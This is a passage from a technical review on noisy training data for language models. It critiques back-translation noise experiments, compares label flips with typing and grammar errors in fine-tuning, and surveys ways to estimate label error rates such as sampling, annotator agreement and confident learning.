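| MNLI, with contrastive term | 61.1 | 61.2 (+0.1) | 62.1 (+1.0) | 62.3 (+1.2) | 53.0 (−8.1) |

Gunel and colleagues compared the two losses at each temperature. Averaged over the four temperatures, the loss with the contrastive term scored higher by 0.4 points on SST-2, 2.5 on QNLI and 7 on MNLI. But it already scored 1.7, 0.6 and 1.9 points higher without any paraphrases, and that part of the lead reflects higher accuracy rather than robustness.

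The contrastive term still made the model more robust on the two sentence-pair tasks, relative to each method's own baseline. On MNLI, cross-entropy lost 6.5 points on average and the contrastive version about 1.5. On QNLI, they lost 2.9 and 1.0. On SST-2, however, cross-entropy gained 0.2 points on average, while the contrastive version lost 1.1. The contrastive version still scored slightly higher on noisy SST-2 data, but only because its baseline was higher.

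The paper reports "consistent improvements" at every noise level, but in its table cross-entropy beat the contrastive version on SST-2 at T = 0.7, 91.7 to 91.2. At T = 0.5, the contrastive version led by only 0.1. The standard deviations on SST-2 are mostly around one point, so these small differences don't mean much.

Noise also appears to help in some cases. The cross-entropy version improved on SST-2 at T = 0.3, and the contrastive version improved on MNLI up to T = 0.7. These gains are about one point, so they may be due to chance, but they're also consistent with mild paraphrases acting as useful extra data.

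The MNLI scores for cross-entropy are harder to explain as an effect of noise. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points at T = 0.3, where the paraphrases are closest to the originals, and then stayed about level until T = 0.9. If damaged text had caused the first drop, the greater damage at T = 0.5 and 0.7 should have lowered accuracy further. Something else about the enlarged training set probably hurt the model.

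### Whether the damage reaches the labels

Gunel and colleagues published samples that show some of the ways a translation can go wrong. A negative review calls a film's young stars "too cute" and its story "too manipulative". At T = 0.9 the young stars become babies and the story becomes an image, but the review is still negative, so its label is correct and the noise is only in the text.

In one MNLI sample, a chemical spill keeps tenants out of their apartment complex. After back-translation at T = 0.9, they are banned from "the medical property because of a blood positive substance". If the other sentence in the pair were "A spill kept people out of their homes", it would follow from the original but not from the paraphrase, so the label "follows" would become wrong. If it were "Tenants could enter freely", the label "contradicts" would still be correct.

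In one QNLI sample, CBS and Sony formed a joint venture in March 1968. After back-translation at T = 0.9, the sample reads that CBS and Sony Records founded CBS in March 1962. The original contains the answer to a question about when the joint venture began, but the paraphrase does not. Errors also occur at low temperatures. At T = 0.3, back-translation changed the description of brain tissue in a question from naturally soft to "omitted naturally".

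These samples suggest why results on SST-2 suffered so little. The sentiment of a review usually rests on several words, and a mistranslated noun rarely reverses it. QNLI and MNLI labels depend on how two texts relate, so a single wrong date or place can make the label wrong. But this is a guess from a handful of samples. Gunel and colleagues did not measure how often a paraphrase stopped fitting its label, so the noise level in their training sets is unknown at every temperature. Islam and colleagues' CILN also starts from damaged inputs, but it avoids this problem by having models label them and counting how many labels change.

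Many researchers who use back-translation assume that it preserves labels. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) says that it does this well. *Exploring multi-task multi-lingual learning of transformer models for hate speech* (2021) doubled its datasets with Google Translate and explicitly assumes that the new text can keep the old label because its meaning is similar.

Some evidence supports this for careful translations. For *PAWS* (2019), a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words, people judged whether the sentences in each pair meant the same, and they said yes for most of the back-translated pairs. But a pair can count as a paraphrase even if a detail has changed, and a QNLI or MNLI label may depend on that detail.

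Back-translation is more likely to make fine-grained labels wrong, such as those for emotions, than coarse ones, such as those for sentiment. In *Lost in Back-Translation*, Troiano, Klinger and Padó (2020) translated English texts with emotion labels into German or Russian and back, using models from the same software family as the one in Gunel and colleagues' test. According to a classifier, the texts lost some of their emotion. In the paper's example, a man who is "furious" at a disregard for rules becomes "worried" about it. The label "anger" no longer fits that sentence, although its sentiment is still negative.

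Back-translated text can drift from its label even without random sampling. In *Beyond Semantics*, Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026) used three language models to translate Reddit comments into five languages and back at T = 0, where the model always picks the most likely word. They trained classifiers on original comments, then tested them on both the originals and the paraphrases against the original emotion labels. The F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are correct, was 2.9 to 4.9 points lower on the paraphrases. Asking the models to preserve the emotions made little difference.

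That fall is not the share of labels that became wrong, because a classifier may mislabel a clumsy sentence whose emotion is intact, or predict the old label by luck when the emotion has been lost. The fall also depends on the classifier: for the same translations by the model EuroLLM, it was 2.9 points with one classifier and 3.7 with another.

Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, came closest to measuring label errors at different temperatures, although they did not use back-translation. In eight tasks, they asked GPT-3 to write texts for a given label, such as positive film reviews, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3. They checked the labels mostly with classifiers trained on real data. Higher temperatures gave more varied texts and less accurate labels.

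BERT models trained on the more varied texts were nevertheless more accurate than those trained on texts generated at T = 0.3, although the wrong labels still lowered their accuracy considerably. Chung and colleagues combined T = 1.3 with a penalty on words that the dataset already contained many times, then replaced every label that did not match the checking classifier's prediction. Relabeling the same texts in this way raised accuracy by 14.4 points. This gain is a best case, because the checking classifier was trained on real data that a developer in this position would not have.

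### The same operation as augmentation

Most researchers who back-translate training data want to improve the model through data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of existing examples so that the model sees more ways of expressing the same thing. Xie and colleagues call an augmentation valid if every altered copy has the same true label as its original. They describe a trade-off between validity and variety. At T = 0, back-translation gives the same faithful paraphrase every time, and at T = 1 the paraphrases are very varied but hard to read. They got their best results at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

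Those are the temperatures at which Gunel and colleagues expected the most noise. Xie and colleagues, however, applied back-translation to unlabelled texts and trained the model to give the same prediction for a text and its paraphrase. In some experiments they ignored texts on which the model was unsure. There, a bad paraphrase weakens the consistency training, whereas in Gunel and colleagues' test it comes with a fixed label that the model has to learn. Still, with 20 labelled film reviews and many unlabelled ones, Xie and colleagues reached an error rate of 4.2% on a large review dataset, so the paraphrases can't have been mostly harmful. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) also used T = 0.9 for its back-translations, but warned that more varied texts are less likely to share the original's label.

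The results for translation models are similarly mixed. Edunov and colleagues found that sampled translations, with a perplexity of 500, trained better translation models than the more predictable output of beam search. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, was 33.5 with sampling and 31.8 with beam search. But Han, Babuschkin and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised neural machine translation with generative language models only*, found that sampling at T = 1 clearly hurt the results. Their English-to-French score was 27.8 with such data and between 34 and 35 with data sampled at T = 0 or 0.3.

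One likely reason for the difference is the amount of clean data. Edunov and colleagues added synthetic pairs to about five million human translations. They also found that sampling lost its advantage when human translations were scarce. Han and colleagues had no human translations, and their model learned from its own output. A dataset of 100 clean examples and 300 paraphrases is closer to the scarce case.

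In both translation studies and in Gunel and colleagues' test of classifiers, the noise was in the input and the training targets were genuine. In *CHARD*, the model learns to write health explanations, so a garbled paraphrase is a garbled target, and the sentence about the Vancouver hospital is label noise. Even so, the two BART models (a kind of encoder that also generates text) did best with one paraphrase per original at T = 0.9, while the larger of two T5 models did best at 0.6. Feng and colleagues had expected the best temperature to lie between 0.6 and 0.7. The gains stopped once the training set was two or three times its original size, and further paraphrases lowered the scores.

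Gunel and colleagues stated that they used back-translation to simulate noise, not to raise performance. But their purpose doesn't change the data, so each score in their table may combine a gain from more varied examples with a loss from damaged ones. A small fall at T = 0.5 might mean little noise, or a lot of noise and a benefit nearly as large as the harm.

### Other explanations for the scores

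The training set grows from 100 examples to 400. With the paper's batch size of 16, one pass takes seven updates on the original set and 25 on the enlarged one. If the number of passes stays the same, the model gets more than three times as many updates on variations of the same 100 sentences. Cross-entropy may have lost 5.2 points on MNLI at T = 0.3 because the model overfitted these sentences. The paper reports no control run with four exact copies of each original, which would have tested this.

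The reported scores are averages of the three best runs out of ten, ranked by validation accuracy. Gunel and colleagues say they did this to reduce the variation between training sets. But if noise makes some runs collapse, the average leaves them out. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the validation set ranks the runs perfectly. The best three of ten would then average about one standard deviation above the mean. If noise doubled the standard deviation from two points to four and left the mean unchanged, the reported average would rise by about two points.

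The clean validation set has 500 examples, five times as many as the original training set. A developer with 600 correct labels would train on most of them. In the same paper, cross-entropy scored 59.2 on MNLI with 100 training examples and 81.4 with 1,000, a difference far larger than any effect of the loss or the temperature. The large clean validation set also makes early stopping more reliable than it would be in most real projects.

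Gunel and colleagues tuned the contrastive method's two extra settings by trying six values of λ and four of τ (24 combinations) and keeping the best on the validation set. For cross-entropy they used one fixed learning rate and dropout rate. This favours the contrastive method, though perhaps not by much, since the same combination was best almost everywhere.

It's also unclear which part of the new method provides the robustness. To test this on clean data, Gunel and colleagues replaced the contrastive term with a second cross-entropy term but kept the rescaled vectors and the division by τ. With 20 training examples, the largest gain in the paper was on QNLI, from 65.0 to 75.7. The version without a contrastive term reached 75.1, so rescaling explains nearly all of that gain. With 100 MNLI examples, however, the version without the contrastive term scored 56.0, below plain cross-entropy,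 and the contrastive version scored 61.1. The noise test did not include this third version, so it can't separate the effect of rescaling from that of the contrastive term.

Other researchers have taken up the contrastive loss. For example, *Supervised Contrastive Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2022) treats pulling examples together and pushing them apart as aims that may conflict. There seems to be no published replication of the noise test. Researchers can now also generate paraphrases with a language model, as *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) did with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That would make a replication easier, but the labels of the new paraphrases would need the same check.

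### A better protocol

A repaired test would start by measuring the noise level, with people who have not seen the original labels labeling a sample of paraphrases at each temperature. With 200 paraphrases and a true error rate of 10%, the estimate would usually fall between 6% and 14%. Each paraphrase should come from a different original, because paraphrases of the same sentence tend to share its difficulties. The same people should also label the originals, since they will disagree with the dataset on some of those, and only the additional disagreement on the paraphrases comes from the translation.

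A classifier would be a cheaper judge but probably not accurate enough. RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned on the full MNLI training set, mislabels about 12% of clean test examples. That rate may well be higher than the error rate it would have to measure.

The test would then compare several training sets of the same size:

| Training set | Texts | Labels | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
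| 100 originals, four copies of each | Clean | Original | Longer training on the same sentences |
| Originals and 300 paraphrases at T = 0 | Nearly clean | Original | Mild augmentation |
| Originals and 300 sampled paraphrases, relabelled by people | Damaged | Corrected | Text noise and variety without label noise |
| Originals and the same 300 paraphrases | Damaged | Original | Text noise, variety and label noise together |
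| Four copies of each original, with labels flipped at the measured rate | Clean | Some wrong | Label noise alone |

The relabelled set and the set with original labels contain the same texts, so any difference in their scores comes from the labels, as in Chung and colleagues' experiment. Relabelling 300 paraphrases for each of ten training sets and four temperatures would take 12,000 judgements, so an experimenter with little money might relabel only those made at T = 0.9. Some paraphrases will fit no class, and the experimenter has to decide in advance whether to drop them.

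Troiano and colleagues reduce label errors without relabelling. Their program generates several translations of each text and keeps the one whose predicted emotion is closest to the original's. This selection almost completely reversed the loss of emotion. The method could supply a noise test with varied paraphrases that mostly keep their labels, but it depends on a good classifier.

The experimenter should also try the same number of settings for both losses and include the version with rescaled vectors but no contrastive term in every noisy condition. The validation set should be no larger than a project with 100 labels could realistically set aside. The experimenter should use the same ten training sets for both losses, to allow paired comparisons, and report all ten runs. The same temperature damages text to different degrees in different translators, so the results should include the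 temperature, the measured share of wrong labels, and how much the paraphrases overlap with the originals.

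## Corrupted inputs compared with corrupted answers

Back-translation damages a text but usually leaves its label correct, while label flipping changes the label and leaves the text intact. Research from before large language models mostly treats wrong labels as more harmful. Frénay and Verleysen give two reasons: an example has many features but only one label, and some features hardly matter for learning while the label always does. They also note an exception for decision trees when many features are damaged. Algan and Ulusoy (2019), who surveyed methods for training deep networks on noisy labels, also describe label noise as more harmful.

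Another reason is that supervised fine-tuning usually computes the loss on the answer alone. The model is therefore trained to write any wrong answers in the data, while a typing error in a question only changes what it reads.

### Flips, typing errors and grammar errors side by side

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tested corrupted inputs and corrupted answers in one experiment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion) to judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews, answer questions about a passage, and translate English into French. They used 10,000 training examples for each of the first two tasks and 20,000 for translation. They updated all of GPT-2's parameters and trained the other two models with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights.

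In each run they corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples, either with the flips described earlier (swapped sentiment labels, unrelated answers or translations) or with one of two kinds of text noise. Typing errors changed, dropped, added or swapped letters in about 10% of the words in an affected text. Grammar errors affected about 15% of the words, with substitutions such as "are" for "is" or "a" for "an". They then tested every model on the same 1,000 clean examples. The scores are accuracy for sentiment, F1 (word overlap with the correct answer) for questions, and BLEU for translation. Each cell gives the results at 20%, 30% and 40%.

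| Task and model | Clean | Flips | Typing errors | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 / 88.8 / 75.5 | 91.7 / 91.3 / 90.9 | 91.4 / 91.3 / 91.4 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 / 81.6 / 57.7 | 94.2 / 94.0 / 94.2 | 94.2 / 94.5 / 94.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 / 95.1 / 85.1 | 94.0 / 94.4 / 94.1 | 94.4 / 94.2 / 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 / 32.6 / 31.6 | 35.3 / 34.9 / 44.0 | 35.8 / 35.7 / 35.7 |
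| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 / 51.9 / 49.7 | 70.0 / 69.6 / 69.6 | 70.7 / 70.5 / 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 / 52.2 / 73.9 | 86.9 / 86.1 / 83.7 | 85.2 / 86.0 / 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 / 2.5 / 1.8 | 5.0 / 4.9 / 4.8 | 5.1 / 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 / 42.4 / 42.7 | 45.3 / 45.4 / 44.5 | 44.0 / 44.9 / 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 / 50.0 / 50.4 | 53.1 / 51.7 / 52.0 | 52.1 / 51.9 / 52.7 |

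At the same percentage of corruption, label flips gave the lowest score in 26 of the 27 comparisons, with Llama-2 on sentiment at 30% the only exception. The researchers put the average loss from label noise at 21%, which matches the mean relative fall at 40% flips. GPT-2's translation score raises that average because it fell by 64%, but its starting BLEU score of 5 was already barely translation. Without GPT-2's translation score, the average is about 16%.

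They also conclude that typing errors mostly improved the scores, but their table doesn't support this. Only 12 of the 27 scores with typing errors are above the clean score. With grammar errors, 16 of the 27 are. Both counts are about what chance would produce if the errors had no effect. On sentiment, every score with damaged inputs is within half a point of the clean one. Qwen2 did answer questions better in all six runs with damaged inputs, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. That could be a real benefit, but all six are compared with the same clean run, and the same pattern would appear if that run happened to score low.

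### How much of the table is chance

Some scores are irregular. Llama-2 classified sentiment better with 30% of the training labels flipped than with none, and answered questions much worse with 30% flipped than with 40%. GPT-2's question-answering score rose from 34.9 to 44.0 as typing errors increased from 30% to 40%.

The researchers checked one result by repeating the experiment with three new seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. With 40% flips, Llama-2's sentiment accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2% with the new seeds, against 85.1% with the original one. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model that scored 27.2% had either learned many labels backwards or often wrote something that wasn't a label. Clean runs with the same three seeds all scored 94.0% or 94.5%.

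The researchers take this as a sign that 40% is close to a critical threshold for Llama-2, where small random differences in training determine whether it learns the task or collapses. This fits the 50% limit for two classes. It also means that a single run is weak evidence of how Llama-2 performs under heavy flipping, and it is probably enough to explain the irregular scores. The broad result still holds, because flipped labels did more damage than corrupted inputs across all three models and tasks.

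Which labels were flipped also mattered. For GPT-2 on sentiment at 40% noise, accuracy fell to 75.5% when the flipped labels belonged to the examples with the most influence on training, but only to 82.3% when they were chosen at random. The main table lists the 75.5% figure, so it overstates the damage from random errors for at least this result.

GPT-2 was the only model with all its parameters updated, so the researchers also trained it with LoRA to see whether the training method explained the differences between models. When 40% of the labels were flipped, it scored 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning. The two methods did about equally well here, but one pair of runs is too little evidence to tell whether LoRA resists noise.

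### What changes inside the models

The study also compared the internal layers of models trained on clean and on noisy data. For sentiment, the researchers trained a small classifier on each layer's output to measure how much of the answer that layer already contained. For the other tasks they used the logit lens, which sends a middle layer's output to the model's final output layer, skipping the layers between. They recorded the rank of the correct first token and averaged 1/rank over the test set, so 1 means the correct token always ranked first and 0.25 could mean it always ranked fourth.

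They measured how similar two models' layers were with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖H′ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ × ‖H′ᵀH′‖)

H holds the clean model's vectors for a layer, with one row per test example, and H′ holds the noisy model's. Both are centred so that each column averages zero, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two layers arrange the examples in the same pattern, even if one pattern is rotated, and falls towards 0 as the patterns diverge.

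Noise left the early layers nearly the same. It mostly changed the later layers, which hold more of the information needed for the task, and label flips changed them most. Attention, which sets how much weight each token gives to the others, changed little. Chance differences between runs can't explain the changes in the layers, because similarity measured by CKA was at least 0.89 between clean models trained with different seeds but only 0.11 to 0.42 under noise.

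The researchers then split the test examples by whether the noisy model still gave the same prediction. For Qwen2 on sentiment with 40% of labels flipped, the final layer's CKA was 0.26 for examples whose prediction changed and 0.61 for the rest, so the model's internal representations can shift considerably even when its prediction stays the same.

Some shift of this kind is expected, because a model that fits randomly flipped labels well gives the same answers with less confidence, so the vectors that produce those answers must differ. The shift does not lower test accuracy, but it may leave the model with less margin on harder texts.

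### Equal percentages are not equal doses

At a nominal noise rate of 40%, label flipping replaces the entire answer in 40% of the examples. Typing errors at the same rate change a tenth of the words in 40% of the texts, or about 4% of all words, and most of those words remain readable. Grammar errors affect about 6% of all words.

Older work on tabular data defined input noise more strictly. SCI2S's *Noisy Data in Data Mining*, a guide from a research group at the University of Granada, counts label noise in the usual way but defines 40% attribute noise as replacing 40% of the entries in every column with random values. The nearest equivalent for text would replace 40% of the words in every review with random ones. A model trained on that would probably lose far more than the half-point differences in the table.

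Corrupting the input as heavily as a flip corrupts the answer would mean replacing the whole review with a different one. In translation data, pairing a French translation with an unrelated English sentence creates the same kind of mismatch as pairing an English sentence with an unrelated French translation. At this extreme, corrupting the input is label noise, so it no longer makes sense to ask which side is worse.

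When the corruption is partial, it matters whether it affects the inputs or the answers. Misspellings make a review slightly less informative about its label, but a flipped label gives the model false information. Even a review scrambled beyond recognition may do little harm, because the model can learn that such texts are uninformative and still learn from the readable ones. It can't disregard a flipped label in the same way, because nothing in the text shows that the label is wrong.

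### The same noise on either side of a translation

Translation allows a fairer comparison, because the same damaged sentence can serve as the source or the target. Zhu, Chen and colleagues did this with Llama-2 in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* (2024). They replaced the German half of English–German sentence pairs with machine-made German, either a translation program's version of the whole sentence or a string of words translated one at a time. They trained some models to translate English into this German and others to translate this German into the original English. They repeated the test with Hausa, which Llama-2 had hardly seen in pre-training, and used training sets of 32 and 1,024 pairs.

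Noise in the target lowered translation quality sharply, and word-by-word noise lowered it more than whole-sentence noise. Noise in the source had a much smaller effect. After training on word-by-word German targets, Llama-2 translated a German sentence meaning "I find that really annoying" as "The find I honestly said very annoying". The model had learned literal translation as a general rule and applied it in translation directions it had not been trained on.

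Noisy German targets did more harm than noisy Hausa ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 was too weak in Hausa to pick up the flaws and imitate them, so it learned only that the task was to translate. A failure to imitate the noise may also explain why unrelated French sentences in 40% of the targets lowered Llama-2's score by less than two BLEU points in the 2026 study, since random sentences, unlike word-by-word translations, have no pattern that a model can copy. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

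In some tests, models trained on noisy sources beat those trained on clean ones. This happened when models trained to translate into English had to translate out of it. Clean training into English can teach a model to always write English, and noise in the source seems to have weakened that tendency. The gain therefore corrected a flaw in the training set-up and does not show that noisy sources are better in general. The direction of translation also changes with whether the noise is in the source or the target, so the design does not completely separate the two effects.

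### Training on noisy instructions

The 2026 study tested its models only on clean inputs, so its results would not show whether a model had learned to cope with typing errors. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tested on both clean and noisy prompts. They took about 123,000 instructions with responses and corrupted 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions, leaving the responses and any accompanying text unchanged. They used six methods in equal shares: deleting common words such as "the", shuffling a quarter of the words, deleting a quarter, replacing a quarter with BERT's guesses, inserting extra words, and misspelling a quarter.

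The models were two sizes each of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, fine-tuned with LoRA or QLoRA. The table gives their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, when none of the instructions in the prompts are corrupted and when all of them are.

| Model | Trained on clean instructions: clean prompts | Noisy prompts | Trained on noisy instructions (100%): clean prompts | Noisy prompts |
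|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74.3 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 65.8 | 60.7 | 66.0 | 61.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 85.8 | 80.5 | 85.8 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 78.1 | 71.4 | 78.6 | 72.8 |

Corrupting every training instruction did no measurable harm on this test, but it gave little protection. Noisy prompts still lowered scores by 4.8 to 5.8 points, compared with 5.1 to 6.7 after clean training. Llama-3.1 70B benefited the most. The reported spread between repeated runs is 0.0 for clean prompts, which suggests that the repetitions re-scored one trained model instead of training new ones. If so, the smaller gains may be chance differences between training runs.

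The largest gain was on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where Qwen-2.5 7B scored 50.6 on noisy prompts after clean training and 54.8 when half its training instructions were noisy. The model had scored 54.9 before any fine-tuning, so training on noisy instructions mostly avoided the loss of robustness that clean training caused.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores for partly noisy prompts can't be right. Before fine-tuning, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 79.9 with clean prompts and 42.7 when all were noisy, so it should score about 71 when a quarter are noisy, but the reported figure is 12.5. The scores for these mixtures rise roughly in proportion to the share of noisy prompts, as though the clean ones added almost nothing to the total. Only the results for entirely clean and entirely noisy prompts seem usable.

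### When damaged inputs help

Alajrami and colleagues suggest that noisy instructions act as regularisation, meaning anything that discourages overfitting. They cite a 1995 result by Christopher Bishop, whose core is easy to see for a model f with one numerical input x and a target y. If random noise with mean zero and variance σ² shifts the input slightly, the average squared error is approximately

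(f(x) − y)² + σ² × f′(x)²

The second term is large where the output changes steeply with the input, so training on noisy inputs favours smoother models. This argument explains the effect on language models only by analogy, because misspelling a word is not a small numerical shift.

A simpler explanation is that the instruction is often redundant. If the text is a long paragraph and the response is a short summary of it, the model can work out the task without a readable instruction. When Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words in every instruction of one dataset, Llama-3.1 8B scored 62.3 on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 60.9 when the words were in order. The difference is about one standard deviation, so the result shows only that word order hardly mattered.

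Training on corrupted inputs can also prepare a model for corrupted inputs in use. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that typing errors in 10% of a prompt lowered the scores of models of every size, with a relative loss of 9.9% for the small Gemma models and 3.7% for the large ones. Ordinary instruction tuning raised the scores but didn't seem to make the models more robust to typing errors, so training on noisy text may still help.

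Training on noisy instructions helps less when the answer depends on the damaged words. Llama-3.1 70B, trained entirely on noisy instructions, correctly answered a question about adjective order when several words were misspelt. It failed on a similar question that was missing the words "sentence" and "order". If a training instruction loses such words, the response may no longer correctly answer what remains.

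Natural typing errors may correlate with the label, a problem that randomly injected errors can't reveal. If customers type complaints in a hurry on their phones and write praise more carefully, a model trained on their reviews could learn to treat misspelt praise as a complaint, even if every training label is correct.

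## Measuring the noise and the damage

The experiments described so far treat a dataset's original labels as correct and count only the errors that a program adds. Before applying these results to real data, a developer has to estimate its noise level, because a result for 20% injected noise means little to someone who does not know whether 2% or 20% of their own labels are wrong.

### Checking a random sample

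The most direct way to measure label noise is to draw examples at random, have experts label them without seeing the recorded labels, and count the differences. If 40 of 400 labels turn out to be wrong, the estimated noise rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 13%. Narrowing the interval to two percentage points either way would take about 860 examples.

If 100 randomly chosen labels are checked and none are wrong, that rules out only noise levels above about 3%. At a noise level r, the chance that all 100 checks come up clean is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once r passes 3%. Ruling out noise above 1% takes about 300 clean checks.

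These intervals assume that the checker fixes the sample size in advance. Someone who recalculates the interval after every check and stops as soon as it looks good will miss the true rate more than 5% of the time. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that hold at every point at once, so the checker may stop at any time, but it usually requires more checks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for estimating the error rate of 33,403 species labels from wildlife cameras in Kenya to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence. An ordinary fixed-size interval needed 1,481 checks, though it relied on an approximation and on knowing the true variance. An existing confidence sequence typically needed 4,021, and the paper's own needed 603. The paper's method groups the labels by species and camera, and experts mostly check large groups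 whose error rate is still uncertain. It then weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that checking some groups more often does not bias the estimate.

A single error rate doesn't show which classes were mistaken for which. In the Kenyan data, the biodiversity score was 8.16 with the recorded labels and 4.94 with the corrected ones. Recording a cow as a lion adds a rare species, while confusing two common, related species changes the score little. In fine-tuning, too, errors that all assign the same wrong class do more harm than scattered errors.

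Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, checked every label in RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned business documents in 16 categories. Seven students inspected the documents over about two years, and the project lead reviewed every doubtful case. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5% of the résumés to 31.3% of the letters, and 84% of the relabelled letters were memos. An earlier sample of 16,000 training documents had put the error rate at 9.8%, while the full check found 10.5% in the training set. Larson and Leach suggest that some inconsistencies, such as press releases filed under two categories, show up only across many documents.

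Their total also depends on what counts as an error. Only 3.8% of the documents belonged in a different category, which is the one kind of error a transition matrix describes. Another 5.2% fitted none of the 16 categories, and 1.5% fitted two or more.

### Agreement and second opinions

Where no trusted answers exist, researchers often measure how well annotators agree. Some agreement is luck, so the usual measure, kappa, corrects for it:

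kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who agree on 90% of items have a kappa of 0.8 if there are two equally common classes. If both put 90% of the items in the same class, chance agreement is 82%, and 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. Larson and Leach's annotators reached 0.74 on a sample of 1,500 documents, using a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

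Agreement between annotators can be used to estimate the noise level only if they make mistakes independently. In that case, two people who each mislabel 10% of the items in a two-class task would disagree on 18% of them. If both follow the same faulty guideline, they agree on the wrong label and the error goes undetected.

A language model is a cheaper way to check labels, but some of its disagreements with them are its own mistakes. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four models relabel 160 examples from each of four datasets whose labels record whether one text is factually consistent with another. Two of the researchers then judged every example where the models' combined answer differed from the recorded label. Depending on the dataset, the models disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the labels, but the researchers found only 6.2% to 21.2% to be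 wrong, and the disagreement rate was 1.6 to 3.6 times the error rate. Nobody checked the examples where the models agreed with the label, so any mistakes they shared were not counted.

The result also depends on which model judges the labels. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), one language model confirmed errors in 191 of 450 suspicious test pairs from *HH-RLHF*, a collection of paired chatbot answers with people's preferences between them. At least two of three models confirmed errors in 118 of the pairs, and all three did in 38.

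The error rate among suspicious examples may not hold for the whole dataset. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked for cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the tested models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. A language model with web search found the key wrong for 23.8% of the questions it checked. The paper explicitly does not extend this figure to the full benchmarks.

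### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a procedure that finds suspicious labels by comparing them with a model's predictions and also estimates the noise level.

1. Split the data into four or five parts. Predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model judges a label it has trained on.
2. Set a threshold for each class: the average probability that the model gives to that class among the reviews that carry its label. Suppose this is 0.9 for "positive" and 0.7 for "negative".
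3. For each review, find the classes whose probability reaches the threshold, and take the most probable one as the likely true class. A review labelled positive with a 0.75 probability of being negative counts as mislabelled. A review labelled negative with a 0.75 probability of being positive reaches neither threshold and counts nowhere.
4. Tabulate the recorded labels against the likely classes, and scale each row up to the full number of reviews with that label. Suppose that, of 1,000 reviews labelled positive, 720 count as positive and 80 as negative. Scaling gives 900 and 100. If 760 of 1,000 reviews labelled negative count as negative and 40 as positive, scaling gives 950 and 50.
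5. Add up the mismatches. Here 150 of 2,000 labels are probably wrong, an estimated noise level of 7.5%.

The developer can then remove the suspicious examples or have people check them. The separate thresholds matter when a model is more confident about one class than another, because a single cut-off would flag too many examples as really belonging to the favoured class.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang proved that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if the noise is class-dependent, the right label is the most common one in every class, and the model's probabilities are close enough to the true ones. When they tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs with 20% of the labels flipped, it found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels, but about a third of the labels it flagged were correct. On Amazon reviews, it wrongly flagged sarcastic ones because its classifier only averaged word vectors.

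The method fails on errors that are both frequent and systematic, because the model learns them. RVL-CDIP contains hundreds of pages with the text "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", most of them labelled as advertisements. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every such test page as an advertisement, including the 11 with other labels. A method that relies on these predictions would flag the 11 exceptions and leave the rest unflagged. Detectors that rank examples by a model's loss have the same weakness.

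### Error rates in widely used datasets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten well-known test sets, then showed the flagged examples to crowd workers. About half of the flagged labels were wrong, which implies an average error rate of at least 3.3%. The true rate could be higher because the workers saw only flagged examples. Experts also examined unflagged ImageNet photographs and found problems with 16% of them, which raised the estimate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%.

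Datasets with longer or more technical answers have much higher label error rates. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked two benchmarks in which a model turns a question into a SQL database query. In one reference answer, the annotator had swapped longitude and latitude. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) covers two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas.

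| Dataset | Task | Share with errors | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
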